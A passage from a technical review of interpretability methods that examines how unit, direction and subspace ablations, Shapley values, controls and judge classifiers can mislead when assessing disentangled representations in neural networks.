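Roy and colleagues describe the discrete model's scores as near zero, but that is true only on dSprites. On the other datasets, its scores were lower than the other models' scores, sometimes only slightly. The explanation for the low scores is still convincing. If the altered value remains closest to the same list entry, the decoder receives the same input as before. The discrete model also had the lowest reconstruction error on dSprites, so its decoder must have been using the code. As a remedy, they propose exchanging list entries directly, which the one-unit swaps in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* already do.

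### Ablating sparse units inside a larger network

A *sparse autoencoder* encodes the internal activations of a trained network as a longer vector in which only a few units are nonzero for any one input. Its decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per unit, and the experimenter can put the result back into the network.

The final output is now the network's own prediction instead of an image, so ablation gives direct evidence about which information the network uses to make that prediction.

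In a sparse code, zero means the unit is off, so zeroing a unit changes nothing on inputs where it is already off. Replacing its activation with the mean turns it slightly on for all of those inputs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that mean replacement shifted the model's score wherever the unit wasn't firing. Zeroing therefore measures what the unit contributes when it is on, while mean replacement measures what its variation contributes overall.

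*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) works with a small model whose true features are known. It presents inputs with only one feature active, zeroes the matching unit, and compares the drop in that feature's output with the average movement of all the others. The reverse test forces the unit on when the feature is absent. In one sanity check, the unit's direction was the opposite of the feature's. Forcing the unit on with the wrong sign pushed the output below zero, where the model cuts it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. A zero in an effect table can therefore come from an intervention with the wrong sign.

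When there are thousands of units, researchers often ablate them in groups. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes one such test, Targeted Probe Perturbation. Researchers select the units most relevant to each class and measure how ablating each group affects every class's probe. Ablating a class's units should lower only that class's probe accuracy.

The model in *Beyond Black Boxes* showed roughly this pattern. It predicts what a mouse is seeing, such as the direction of moving stripes, from activity in the mouse's visual cortex. Inserting the sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and the ablations are measured against this lower accuracy. Zeroing the units tuned to stripes at 0 degrees mainly worsened predictions for that direction. Zeroing the units associated with SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, reduced accuracy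 at recognising recordings from those cells from 0.73 to 0.56. Accuracy for VIP cells, another type, did not change significantly.

The removal was incomplete, which the researchers attribute to units that carry information about both cell types. Some loss in the SST result was likely, because they chose the units with a logistic regression that predicted cell type and scored the damage with the same kind of classifier.

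*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter series of ablations. The network processes light detected in Antarctic ice and condenses each event into 256 numbers. Its direction head estimates where the neutrino came from using only these numbers. The sparse autoencoder rewrites them as 1,024 units, about 16 of which are active at a time. Replacing the 256 numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the estimated direction by 0.65 degrees on average, while replacing them with their mean moved it by 56 degrees. Changing these numbers could therefore have a large effect on the estimate, and if ablating a unit had no effect, poor reconstruction could not explain why.

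One unit responded to bright events with little noise. It took a higher value on such an event than on a dim, noisy one 91% of the time. Zeroing it increased the direction error by 0.034 degrees, about the same as zeroing unrelated units that fire equally often (0.024 degrees). Removing 194 units with similar response patterns had no effect, and neither did writing the values from clean events into noisy ones. The network had stored the quality of the event, but the direction head barely used it.

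Another unit, which they call a brightness-support unit, behaved very differently. They found a counterpart in each of four separately trained sparse autoencoders, and zeroing it increased the direction error by 11.6 to 14.8 degrees. When they multiplied its value by a range of factors, the error was lowest at the natural value and rose in a V shape on either side, so the direction head was not simply treating a larger value as a brighter event.

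The unit's average value rises with brightness, but its value for a single event is a poor guide to whether that event is bright or dim. The unit is somewhat like the toy unit g. Multiplying g by s makes the decoder output s × n, with an error of |s − 1|. This error also forms a V with its lowest point at the natural value. The researchers conclude that the unit keeps the representation in its normal form. The V shape supports the idea that the head needs the unit's natural value, but it doesn't show what the unit represents.

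Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the direction error would be. Zeroing the bright-and-clean unit, which had made no difference to the direction head, typically raised the predicted error by more than a third. Removing the group of 194 units more than doubled it. Both effects appeared with all four sparse autoencoders and were much larger than those of the matched controls. Because a unit can matter to one part of a network and not to another, an effect table applies only to the decoder or head whose outputs were measured.

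## Why the effect of one unit can mislead

An effect table can mislead even when the replacement value is sensible, because it lists the effects of ablating units one at a time, and a network can store a factor in several units together. Two more toy codes illustrate this. In both, ablating a unit sets it to its mean of zero.

Toy code E has two units that both equal t and a third that equals n. The decoder adds the two copies of t and takes the sign of the sum. If one copy is zero, the other still determines the sign, so ablating either changes nothing. Ablating both makes the sum zero, and the decoder has to guess t. (With a value from a random input, ablating one copy would cost 25 points, because the copies would contradict each other half the time.)

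Toy code F has two units, and each mixes the factors:

u₁ = (t + n)/√2

u₂ = (t − n)/√2

The decoder takes t from the sign of u₁ + u₂ and n from the sign of u₁ − u₂. If t and n differ, u₁ is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. If they are equal, u₂ is already zero, so setting u₁ to zero leaves the decoder to guess both factors. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 75% for each factor, and ablating u₂ has the same effect.

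| Ablated part | Loss for t (points) | Loss for n (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Code E, one copy of t | 0 | 0 |
| Code E, both copies of t | 50 | 0 |
| Code F, u₁ | 25 | 25 |
| Code F, u₂ | 25 | 25 |
| Code F, the sum u₁ + u₂ | 50 | 0 |
| Code F, the difference u₁ − u₂ | 0 | 50 |

The last two rows show the effect of ablating a *direction*, a weighted sum of units. Setting the sum to zero while keeping the difference removes t and leaves n intact. Code F separates the factors as well as the ideal code does, but along directions at 45 degrees to its units. So a unit can carry a factor even if its entry in an effect table is zero, and two large entries in a row don't show that the factors are entangled in the code.

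Code D, whose decoder multiplies t and t × n to get n, really is entangled in this sense. If we zero a direction at 45 degrees to the units, such as their sum, the decoder still gets n right when it has one value but guesses when it has the other, so accuracy for n falls by 25 points. Zeroing any other direction lowers it by 50 points, so zeroing a direction never removes t without also reducing accuracy for n.

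### The dispute over selective units

Many units in image classifiers respond mainly to one kind of object, and it is natural to assume that these units matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They scored each unit's *class selectivity* as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A score of 1 means that only one class activates the unit. They then set units to zero, which did less damage in their networks than using the mean, and measured the effect on the test loss. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a small MNIST network. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so the more selective units there tended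 to matter less.

Morcos and colleagues also ablated more and more units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. They concluded that networks that generalise well rely less on single directions, and that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

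Their results with dropout suggest one way that redundancy arises. Copying information to several units protects a network when some are randomly zeroed, but making more copies than the dropout rate requires adds no benefit. Their networks lost little accuracy until the ablated fraction exceeded the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. The task block of Jaiswal and colleagues' 2018 model could contain similar copies, because dropout is always applied to that block before it reaches the decoder.

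Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides most of the effect of ablating a unit. They studied AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The more selective a unit was, the larger the drop tended to be in the class it affected most.

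Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest of 365 changes would look substantial even for an unimportant unit. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions helps with this problem. They rotated the layer's activity at random, zeroed one rotated coordinate and rotated back. Real units had larger maximum effects on a class than these directions did, so this network's units were special in a way that code F's are not.

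The two papers' results are compatible. Both found that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues showed that the damage is concentrated in a few classes. An effect table with a single column for digit identity can obscure the same kind of damage. If a unit matters only for 8s, and 8s are a tenth of the data, even misclassifying every 8 would lower overall accuracy by at most 10 points.

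Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective units, because it removes them from a network that has already learned to use them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore trained networks with a loss term that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Discouraging it improved one network's test accuracy by over 2%. In another, they could reduce average selectivity about 20-fold while test accuracy fell by about 2%. Encouraging it lowered accuracy in every network. They also checked that the selectivity had not simply moved to other directions. So image classifiers usually learn selective units but can do without most of them.

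Work on language models often finds single-unit effects too small to interpret. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), the median effect of ablating one neuron was about a quarter of the smallest effect the method could measure. Adding up the individual effects also didn't predict the effect of ablating neurons together. Across 50 groups of 100 neurons each, the sum was always negative, but ablating the whole group had a positive effect on the model's loss in 90% of cases.

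*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "of", from content words. Ablating the unit changed the loss by less than 0.001, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The paper attributes the difference to redundancy, since many units carry the same feature.

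Some units do have large and specific effects. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in number puzzles. Some of its neurons respond when only one digit can go in a particular cell. On boards with two such cells, ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of that cell's correct digit by 0.59 and barely affected the other cell. An effect like this is good evidence that the model uses the ablated neurons, but a missing effect is much harder to interpret.

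### Testing subspaces instead of units

In neuropsychology, a *double dissociation* is a pair of injuries where one impairs ability A but spares ability B, and the other impairs B but spares A. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations in networks whose individual units each seem to contribute to many tasks.

They multiply a network's activity by an invertible matrix Q and divide the result into three groups of coordinates, one for task A, one for task B and one for everything else. Each group defines a *subspace*, a set of directions in the original activity. They compare three levels of freedom for Q:

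- **Units:** Q can only reorder the units, so each group is a set of units.
- **Rotations:** Q can also rotate the activity, which preserves lengths and angles.
- **Invertible linear maps:** Q can also stretch and shear the activity, up to a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

The levels are nested, so the best result at one level can't be worse than the best at the level before it. Code F needs a rotation, while a code whose units are t + n and n needs a general linear map to recover the exact factors. In that second code, the directions for t and n meet at 45 degrees, and a rotation can't change that angle. A general linear map can subtract the second unit from the first, which recovers t.

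To ablate a subspace, Saha and colleagues apply Q, set the group's coordinates to zero, apply the inverse of Q and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss)

When one task's subspace is ablated, the intended loss is the fall in accuracy on that task, and the unintended loss is the fall in accuracy on the other task. If t and n are the two tasks, code F scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for units and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 after a rotation. Code D scores 0 at every level. The index normally can't exceed the network's accuracy minus chance accuracy, so 0.5 is a perfect score in the toy world.

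The main experiment used 256-unit recurrent networks, which update their activity step by step and were trained on 11 tasks at once. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues trained Q so that linear readouts could perform each task from its own subspace, then ran the ablations on new trials. They compared two activation functions: tanh, which keeps each unit's response between −1 and 1, and softplus, which keeps it positive but sets no upper limit.

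| Level | DDI, softplus networks | DDI, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear maps | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Judged by their units, the tanh networks don't separate the two tasks at all, and a more thorough search for groups of units raised their score only to 0.08. Looking at subspaces instead reveals much of the separation, which doesn't line up with individual units. Ablating units worked much better in softplus networks because 74% of their units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

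The exact scores should be treated with some caution, partly because the linear scores are the best over every subspace size and stretching limit tested. During training, Saha and colleagues also kept the version of Q with the largest intended losses, which favours a high index, although they measured the final scores on new trials. The linear score for softplus networks is below the rotation score, which couldn't happen if the search always found the best map, so a low score doesn't rule out a separation.

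Ten tanh networks were also trained to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. Units and rotations gave scores near zero, but linear maps reached 0.28 with 15 dimensions per subspace. That is a stronger separation than it looks, because the highest possible score was about 0.37, the gap between the networks' accuracy of about 87% and the 50% expected from guessing.

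| Ablated subspace | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Leftover | 72% | 72% |

Both tasks do worse without the leftover subspace, so it holds more than nuisance information. Saha and colleagues suggest that it holds shared or redundant task information. It can also contain factors that neither named subspace was trained to hold. When the researchers trained one subspace for an image's exact content and another for its category, the leftover subspace was the best of the three at finding images in the same artistic style.

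Directions in these networks can be redundant, just as units can. A single direction explained 77% of the variation in motion strength, and another explained 76% for colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a point. A direction that predicts a factor well can be unnecessary if other directions carry enough of the same information.

### Vision, language and the risk of fitting the answer

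Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to image classifiers and language models. Their experiments tested *retrieval*, meaning whether the nearest neighbours in a subspace share the property it should hold, although the abstract describes the results as ablations. For images, content was the scene and style was the artistic rendering. In Swin-Base, an attention-based classifier, searches in the style subspace returned 1.1 times as many style matches as searches in the content subspace when Q could only reorder units. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. For content matches, the ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other architectures showed the same pattern, but ResNets separated style poorly even with a linear map.

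The language experiment separated sentence structure from meaning. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, groups of units gave no advantage at finding the closest match for either property. With a linear map, the wrong subspace succeeded 95% less often than the right one for structure and 79% less often for meaning. These results are good evidence that linear maps can separate information about the two properties, but showing that the models use the subspaces separately would take an ablation.

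A flexible map trained on labels might simply produce the separation the experimenter wants. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the ten motion and colour networks. The learned maps averaged a DDI of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled labels. Pairs of tasks that share most of their computation also stayed close to zero, reaching at most 0.052 even at the best settings.

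So the method doesn't find a double dissociation for arbitrary labels. But the experimenter still chooses which two functions to separate, and a successful split doesn't show that the network's activity can be divided naturally in only one way. Ablating a learned subspace can also change the network's behavior through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

### Compensation by later layers

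So far, the decoder's rule has been simple enough to write down. In a deep network, ablating one component changes the input to every later layer, and some of those layers may respond in ways that reduce the damage, which researchers call *self-repair*. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites reports of it in attention layers and in models whose layers had been swapped. In GPT-2 small, researchers found "backup" attention heads that appeared to take over when they ablated the heads that normally supply a name.

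Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backup is usually already active before the ablation. Suppose an early neuron adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the early one adds. The total is 6. Ablating the early neuron lowers the total to 0, while the later neuron's contribution rises from −4 to 0. That rise looks like a backup switching on, but the later neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

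To test this idea, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. They identified one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the verdict, then varied this signal from its natural strength (+1) through zero to the value for the opposite answer (−1). A spare part would do nothing until the signal became weak enough. A standing rule would give a straight line:

contribution of the later component = a + γ × signal strength

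Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two new strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This supports the view that these components, at least, follow a standing rule. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose components whose weights were visibly linked to words about truth or falsity.

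In the two-neuron example, ablation correctly measures how much worse the output is without the neuron (6), but not how much the neuron adds directly (10). The later layers of an image decoder could create the same gap, so a small entry in an effect table may be the difference between two large contributions.

### Ablating units together

The obvious remedy is to ablate several units at once and subtract the sum of their separate losses from the joint loss, which gives their *interaction*. For t in code E, the joint loss is 50 points and the separate losses are 0, so the interaction is +50. For either factor in code F, it is 50 − (25 + 25) = 0. For n in code D, the loss is 50 points whether one unit is ablated or both, so the interaction is 50 − (50 + 50) = −50. A positive interaction suggests that the units can replace each other, and a negative one suggests that the decoder needs them together.

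Positive interactions, in which removing parts of a network together does more damage than their separate effects would predict, are common. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found them between pairs of units in a small MNIST network. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ablated whole blocks of an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. In the smallest model, removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points, almost four times the corresponding sum.

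Testing every combination of units soon becomes impractical. A code with 1,024 units has 523,776 pairs, and testing pairs would still miss a factor with three copies. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which repeatedly removed the unit that most reduced accuracy on one class. Removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units did almost nothing. Some of that difference is expected, because the search selects units for the damage their removal does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups more directly by removing the main components first and then looking for components that seemed weaker but have become important.

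In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) exchange one channel at a time between two generated images, map which pixels change, and group channels with similar maps. They then exchange whole groups, reasoning that single neurons may be too small to be meaningful on their own. The method needs no labels, but it might miss the redundancy that makes grouping necessary, because two channels that are exact copies could both have empty maps.

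### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are units, and the winnings v(S) are the accuracy for a factor when only the units in the set S are intact. We start with every unit ablated, restore them one by one in a random order, and record how much accuracy each one adds. A unit's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. With two units there are two orders, so

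φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

For t in code E, restoring the first copy alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and restoring it after the second adds nothing. Its value is the average of these two gains, ½ × 50 + ½ × 0 = 25 points. The second copy's value is also 25, so together they account for the 50 points that the factor adds, whereas single-unit ablation gave both copies zero.

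| Code and factor | Neither unit intact | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code E, t (two copies) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25 and 25 |
| Code F, t (rotated) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 25 and 25 |
| Code D, n (product) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 25 and 25 |

Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they don't show why it is shared. They are the same for a pair of copies, a rotated pair and a pair that works only together, even though the interactions are +50, 0 and −50 respectively. They also depend on which units are chosen. After a rotation, one direction in code F would get all 50 points for t.

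Computing Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of units, which means 1,024 subsets for 10 units and over a million for 20. Researchers can instead average over a sample of random orders, which introduces some sampling error. Most of these subsets also ablate several units at once, so the decoder receives codes even less like those it was trained on.

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) describes a related score based on random masks that keep some units and set the rest to zero. Masks that leave the model's answers correct get more weight, and a unit counts as important if its presence in the weighted masks is easy to predict. Redundancy still lowers this score. In the toy world, each copy of t in code E would score 0.015 bits, compared with 0.082 bits for a single unit holding t.

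### Random subspaces as controls

Removing part of a network's activity can do damage whatever that part contains, so the effect of removing a learned subspace needs to be compared with the effect of removing another one. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* uses random subspaces with the same number of dimensions for this comparison. In the ablations mentioned earlier, which used images of black and white dots, the researchers removed the subspace for either the number of dots or the proportion that were white, then tested a fixed readout of the other quantity.

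The researchers then altered the activity of 12 trained networks to change the angle between the two subspaces. A wider angle reduced the damage that removing one quantity did to the other, while the accuracy of newly fitted decoders hardly changed. Two networks can therefore represent both quantities equally well but differ in how much removing one damages the other.

A random subspace is often a weak control. In a network with D dimensions, a random subspace with k dimensions contains on average k/D of the variation in activity. For two dimensions out of 256, that is less than 1%, while a subspace learned from the data may contain most of the variation. This could partly explain the 148-fold difference for the function-word direction. A stricter test would use control subspaces that contain as much variation as the learned one.

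Studies that ablate sets of units also have to choose controls. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that ablating class-specific neurons in an audio model affected classification more than ablating random neurons. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) also matches the controls on how often and how strongly the neurons respond. It notes that with only two classes, any set of neurons that shifts the decision will look specific to one of them.

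Kousar and Zia used a control that matches the size of the disturbance an ablation causes. Replacing a block's output with its mean shifts the network's activity by some amount in each channel, and their control applies the same shifts to the wrong channels. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a single block caused an average loss of 0.34 points, and the control caused almost exactly the same loss. These ablations therefore mostly measured how fragile the network was at that point, not what the block had computed. Ablating all six attention blocks together caused a loss of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for the strictest control, so most of that loss did depend on what the blocks had computed.

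Such a control can also disrupt the model too much. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the shuffled shifts caused a 10.1-point drop, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4 points. Shuffling can put large values into channels that normally carry small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision that kept each shift in its own channel and reversed the sign of about half of them. The two controls gave largely similar results.

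## What the decoder and the judge can hide

In a swap or an ablation, the experimenter changes the code but measures the output. The result therefore also depends on whether the decoder renders the factor and whether the judge identifies it correctly.

Suppose a swap test in the toy world gives 50% transfer, which is chance. At least three different faults could be responsible:

- The encoder never put n in the code.
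- The nuisance block holds n, but the decoder draws every output with n = +1.
- The decoder draws n correctly, but the judge always answers +1.

The code is ideal in the second case, and the whole model is ideal in the third. Ablation doesn't distinguish the three cases either, because ablating the nuisance unit leaves the judge's accuracy at 50% in all of them. Three other measurements do, and none requires a swap.

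| Fault | Probe for n on the code | Person reading plain reconstructions | Judge on plain reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the code | chance | chance | chance |
| In the code but not drawn | above chance | chance | chance |
| Drawn but misread | above chance | above chance | chance |

A probe at chance is weaker evidence than a probe that succeeds, since a more flexible one might still find the factor.

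### What a pixel loss leaves out

Squared pixel error weights factors as unequally in training as in scoring. A factor's weight depends on how many pixels it changes and by how much, regardless of whether it matters for the task. Suppose half of a set of black 256 by 256 scans carry a white mark of 4 by 4 pixels. A decoder with no information about the mark does best by drawing it mid-grey every time, which gives an error of 0.5² per pixel, or 4 in total. Suppose the scans also come in two brightness levels, 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring brightness gives an error of only 0.025² per pixel, but over 65,536 pixels this adds up to 41. Learning the barely visible difference in brightness therefore reduces the error about ten times as much as learning the obvious mark.

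A variational autoencoder also pays a penalty for every unit it uses. Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, each factor has its own unit, and training minimises

½ × squared error + β × penalty

Let λ be the squared error added by ignoring a factor. At the minimum, the factor gets a unit only if λ is greater than β, and the decoder then draws it at a fraction 1 − β/λ of its true contrast. With β = 1, the mark appears at 75% of its contrast and the brightness difference at 98%. With β = 10, the mark drops out of the code and the brightness difference falls to 76%. Real networks aren't linear, but the same trade-off applies to them.

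Strong regularisation blurs the output because the code doesn't specify where the edge of a stroke lies. The decoder then minimises squared error by averaging the possible positions, which produces a grey band.

In practice, an autoencoder can lose small marks in an image. Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, trained variational autoencoders with ten units on medical images and then trained classifiers on the codes. They also tried Covid-19 chest X-rays in which earlier classifiers had used small tokens as a shortcut. The latent features did not capture these tokens because they were too small. Swapping or ablating units in such a model would not reveal a shortcut that other classifiers are known to use.

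Their other datasets show that the amount of blur depends on how the model is set up. More units gave better reconstructions of the medical images, but there were then too many for a person to inspect. Raising β hardly changed the reconstructions, because in their version β multiplies only the part of the penalty that measures dependence between units.

The code can also lose information about the task. On retinal scans, a classifier trained on the frozen code reached a balanced accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 82.8% when training also adjusted the encoder. The frozen code had probably lost much of the information needed for the diagnosis, or held it in a form that the classifier couldn't learn to use from the small labelled part of the data.

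Compact codes also reconstruct ordinary photographs poorly. *CounterFlow* (2026) compares several image-editing methods but runs one only on MNIST, because the small variational code that method needs produces dominant reconstruction artefacts when scaled to CIFAR-10.

### Detail that the code never held

A powerful generator has the opposite problem. If it has learned to produce realistic images, it will draw a sharp edge in a likely place, rather than a grey band, when the code doesn't specify the edge's position. Nobody can tell from the image alone that the position didn't come from the code.

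*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on face photographs that changed the label for smiling in a model with 42 latent variables at different resolutions. When all 42 variables came from the original photograph, the output matched the new label with an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. When only 8 did and the model generated the rest, the score rose to 0.93, but the distance between a photograph and its reconstruction, with the label unchanged, rose from 3.7 to 20.9. The edits scored higher with the judge because the model kept less of the original face.

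Filling in can also make a missing factor look present. In the correlated toy world, t and n are equal in 90% of inputs. If the code holds only t, a decoder that always draws n equal to t will still get n right in 90% of plain reconstructions. Scoring the common and rare combinations separately shows that the decoder is guessing, because all its errors fall on the rare ones, where it always gets n wrong.

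### What to compare the judge's score with

Suppose a judge names the digit correctly in 99% of real images, 80% of plain reconstructions and 76% of swapped outputs. The swap accounts for only four points of the 23-point drop between real images and swapped outputs, because the other 19 are already lost in plain reconstruction. With ten digits, chance is 10%, so the swap kept 66 of the reconstructions' 70 points above chance, or 94%.

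The baseline has to match the factor being measured. The baseline for preservation is the judge's accuracy on reconstructions of the input that supplied the task block, and the baseline for transfer is its accuracy on reconstructions of the input that supplied the nuisance block.

The four-point drop is also a net figure. Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge was right about 800 reconstructions and 760 swaps. The swap may have spoiled 40 outputs, or spoiled 140 while another 100 came out right by luck. Comparing the results pair by pair would show which happened. With only 100 images in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about six points, so a drop that size could easily be noise.

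The 19 points lost before the swap include both the model's errors and the judge's. People can separate the two by labelling a sample of reconstructions. If people identify the right digit in 95% of the sample and the judge does so in only 80%, then at least 15 of the 19 points come from the judge misclassifying reconstructions.

If the judge can't identify a factor from plain reconstructions better than chance, a swap can't lower its accuracy. For example, if its accuracy on a two-way slant factor is 50% both before and after the swap, the code may separate slant perfectly, mix it completely with other factors, or not contain it at all. Ablating a unit can't lower that accuracy either, so the entries in the slant column of the effect table should read "not measurable" rather than "no effect".

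A judge can also be flawed, especially if its training data are biased. Monteiro and colleagues coloured MNIST digits so that the colour nearly always depended on the digit. A judge trained on these images correctly identified the digit in 90.67% of test images whose colours were independent of the digit, compared with 99.18% for a judge trained on independent colours. Resampling the biased data to break the link between digit and colour raised accuracy to 96.70%. The ranking of the models they were comparing changed only slightly, so a biased judge may still be usable for comparisons. It is riskier to use for absolute scores, because swaps are designed to produce unusual combinations, and a judge that infers the digit from its colour gets these wrong.

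### Good reconstructions with poor swaps

Perfect reconstruction didn't guarantee good swaps in the toy codes, and the same is true of trained models. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) report reconstruction quality and swap accuracy for models that divide an image's code into a common block and a "salient" block, which should hold only what distinguishes one group of images from another. In the table, the groups are retinal scans showing two conditions, diabetic macular edema and drusen. Reconstruction quality is in decibels, and an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. Swap accuracy is the share of outputs that a judge assigns to the intended condition, with chance at 50%.

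| Model | Reconstruction, edema | Reconstruction, drusen | Swap accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-cVAE | 23.4 | 26.2 | 66.5% |
| SepVAE | 23.9 | 26.3 | 59.7% |
| Double InfoGAN | 16.8 | 18.9 | 83.2% |
| He and Gori, one salient block | 23.8 | 25.0 | 62.7% |
| The same, with refinement | 38.2 | 39.0 | 68.9% |
| He and Gori, a salient block for each condition | 26.5 | 24.7 | 87.6% |
| The same, with refinement | 38.1 | 39.0 | 86.3% |

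The two refined models reconstruct almost perfectly and equally well, but their swap accuracies differ by 17 points. A model with only one salient block keeps the other condition's features in the common block, where a swap can't exchange them.

Double InfoGAN has by far the worst reconstructions, yet it has higher swap accuracy than several models that reconstruct better. Swap accuracy measures only whether the output shows the intended condition, not whether it still shows the same retina, so a generator that drew any typical scan of that condition would score well.

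The refinement greatly improved reconstruction but barely changed the swaps. One likely reason is that the refined model is also trained to rebuild real images from features that a separate encoder takes directly from the image. Those features don't pass through the common and salient blocks, so a near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence of what the blocks hold.

He and Gori trained the judge on real images and don't report its accuracy on plain reconstructions. This probably matters little for the refined models, since their reconstructions are so close to the originals, but some of the apparent swap failures in the blurrier models could be errors by the judge.

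They also measure realism with FID, a distance between two collections of images. For the refined model with two salient blocks, FID was 5.4 and 3.9 for reconstructions but 39.2 and 55.9 for swaps. This gap exaggerates the damage from swapping. As *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) points out, FID is too low when the two collections share most of their pixels, as reconstructions and their originals do.

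### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

Decoders get much of the blame when a model can't produce a new combination of familiar factors. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether the decoder was at fault. They trained models to take one factor from one image and the rest from another, much as in a swap test, and left whole ranges of combinations out of the training data. In one dataset, squares never appeared on the right side of the image, though other shapes did.

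On the training images, the best models separated the factors very well. When they were given a square on the right, an unfamiliar combination, their reconstructions typically had the correct position but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse. The codes showed that the error began in the encoder, which placed these squares near the codes of shapes it had seen in that position, so the decoder never received the code for a square on the right.

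The encoder might still have failed because it was trained together with a poor decoder. Montero and colleagues therefore trained a decoder on every combination of factor values, froze it, and trained a new encoder with it on data that excluded the squares on the right. The new encoder also failed in most cases. Encoders trained to output the factor values directly, without a decoder, failed on the missing combinations too.

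The models succeeded when the two factors controlled separate parts of the image, such as the colours of the floor and the wall. They consistently failed with shape and position, which jointly determine the same pixels. A different decoder design, which earlier work had found to help, handled circles missing from the centre of the image but failed once the dataset contained a second shape.

These experiments show that the encoder fails, but they don't test whether the decoder would have succeeded. That would require holding a good encoder fixed and training a new decoder on the restricted data. A swap test on held-out combinations comes close. Reconstructing an input with a held-out combination tests the encoder and decoder together, while building it from the blocks of two familiar inputs tests the decoder. If the swap works and the reconstruction doesn't, the failure is in the encoder.

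### Small changes in the code, large changes in the output

Measuring changes in the code directly, instead of in the output, can also be misleading, as Resani and Shi (2026) found in *Do-JEPA*. Their models predict how a scene will change after an action. In one experiment, an agent pushes a block, and a pattern around the border of the image is a nuisance factor that should not affect the prediction. The researchers trained the models with a penalty on any change in the predicted effect when only the pattern changed.

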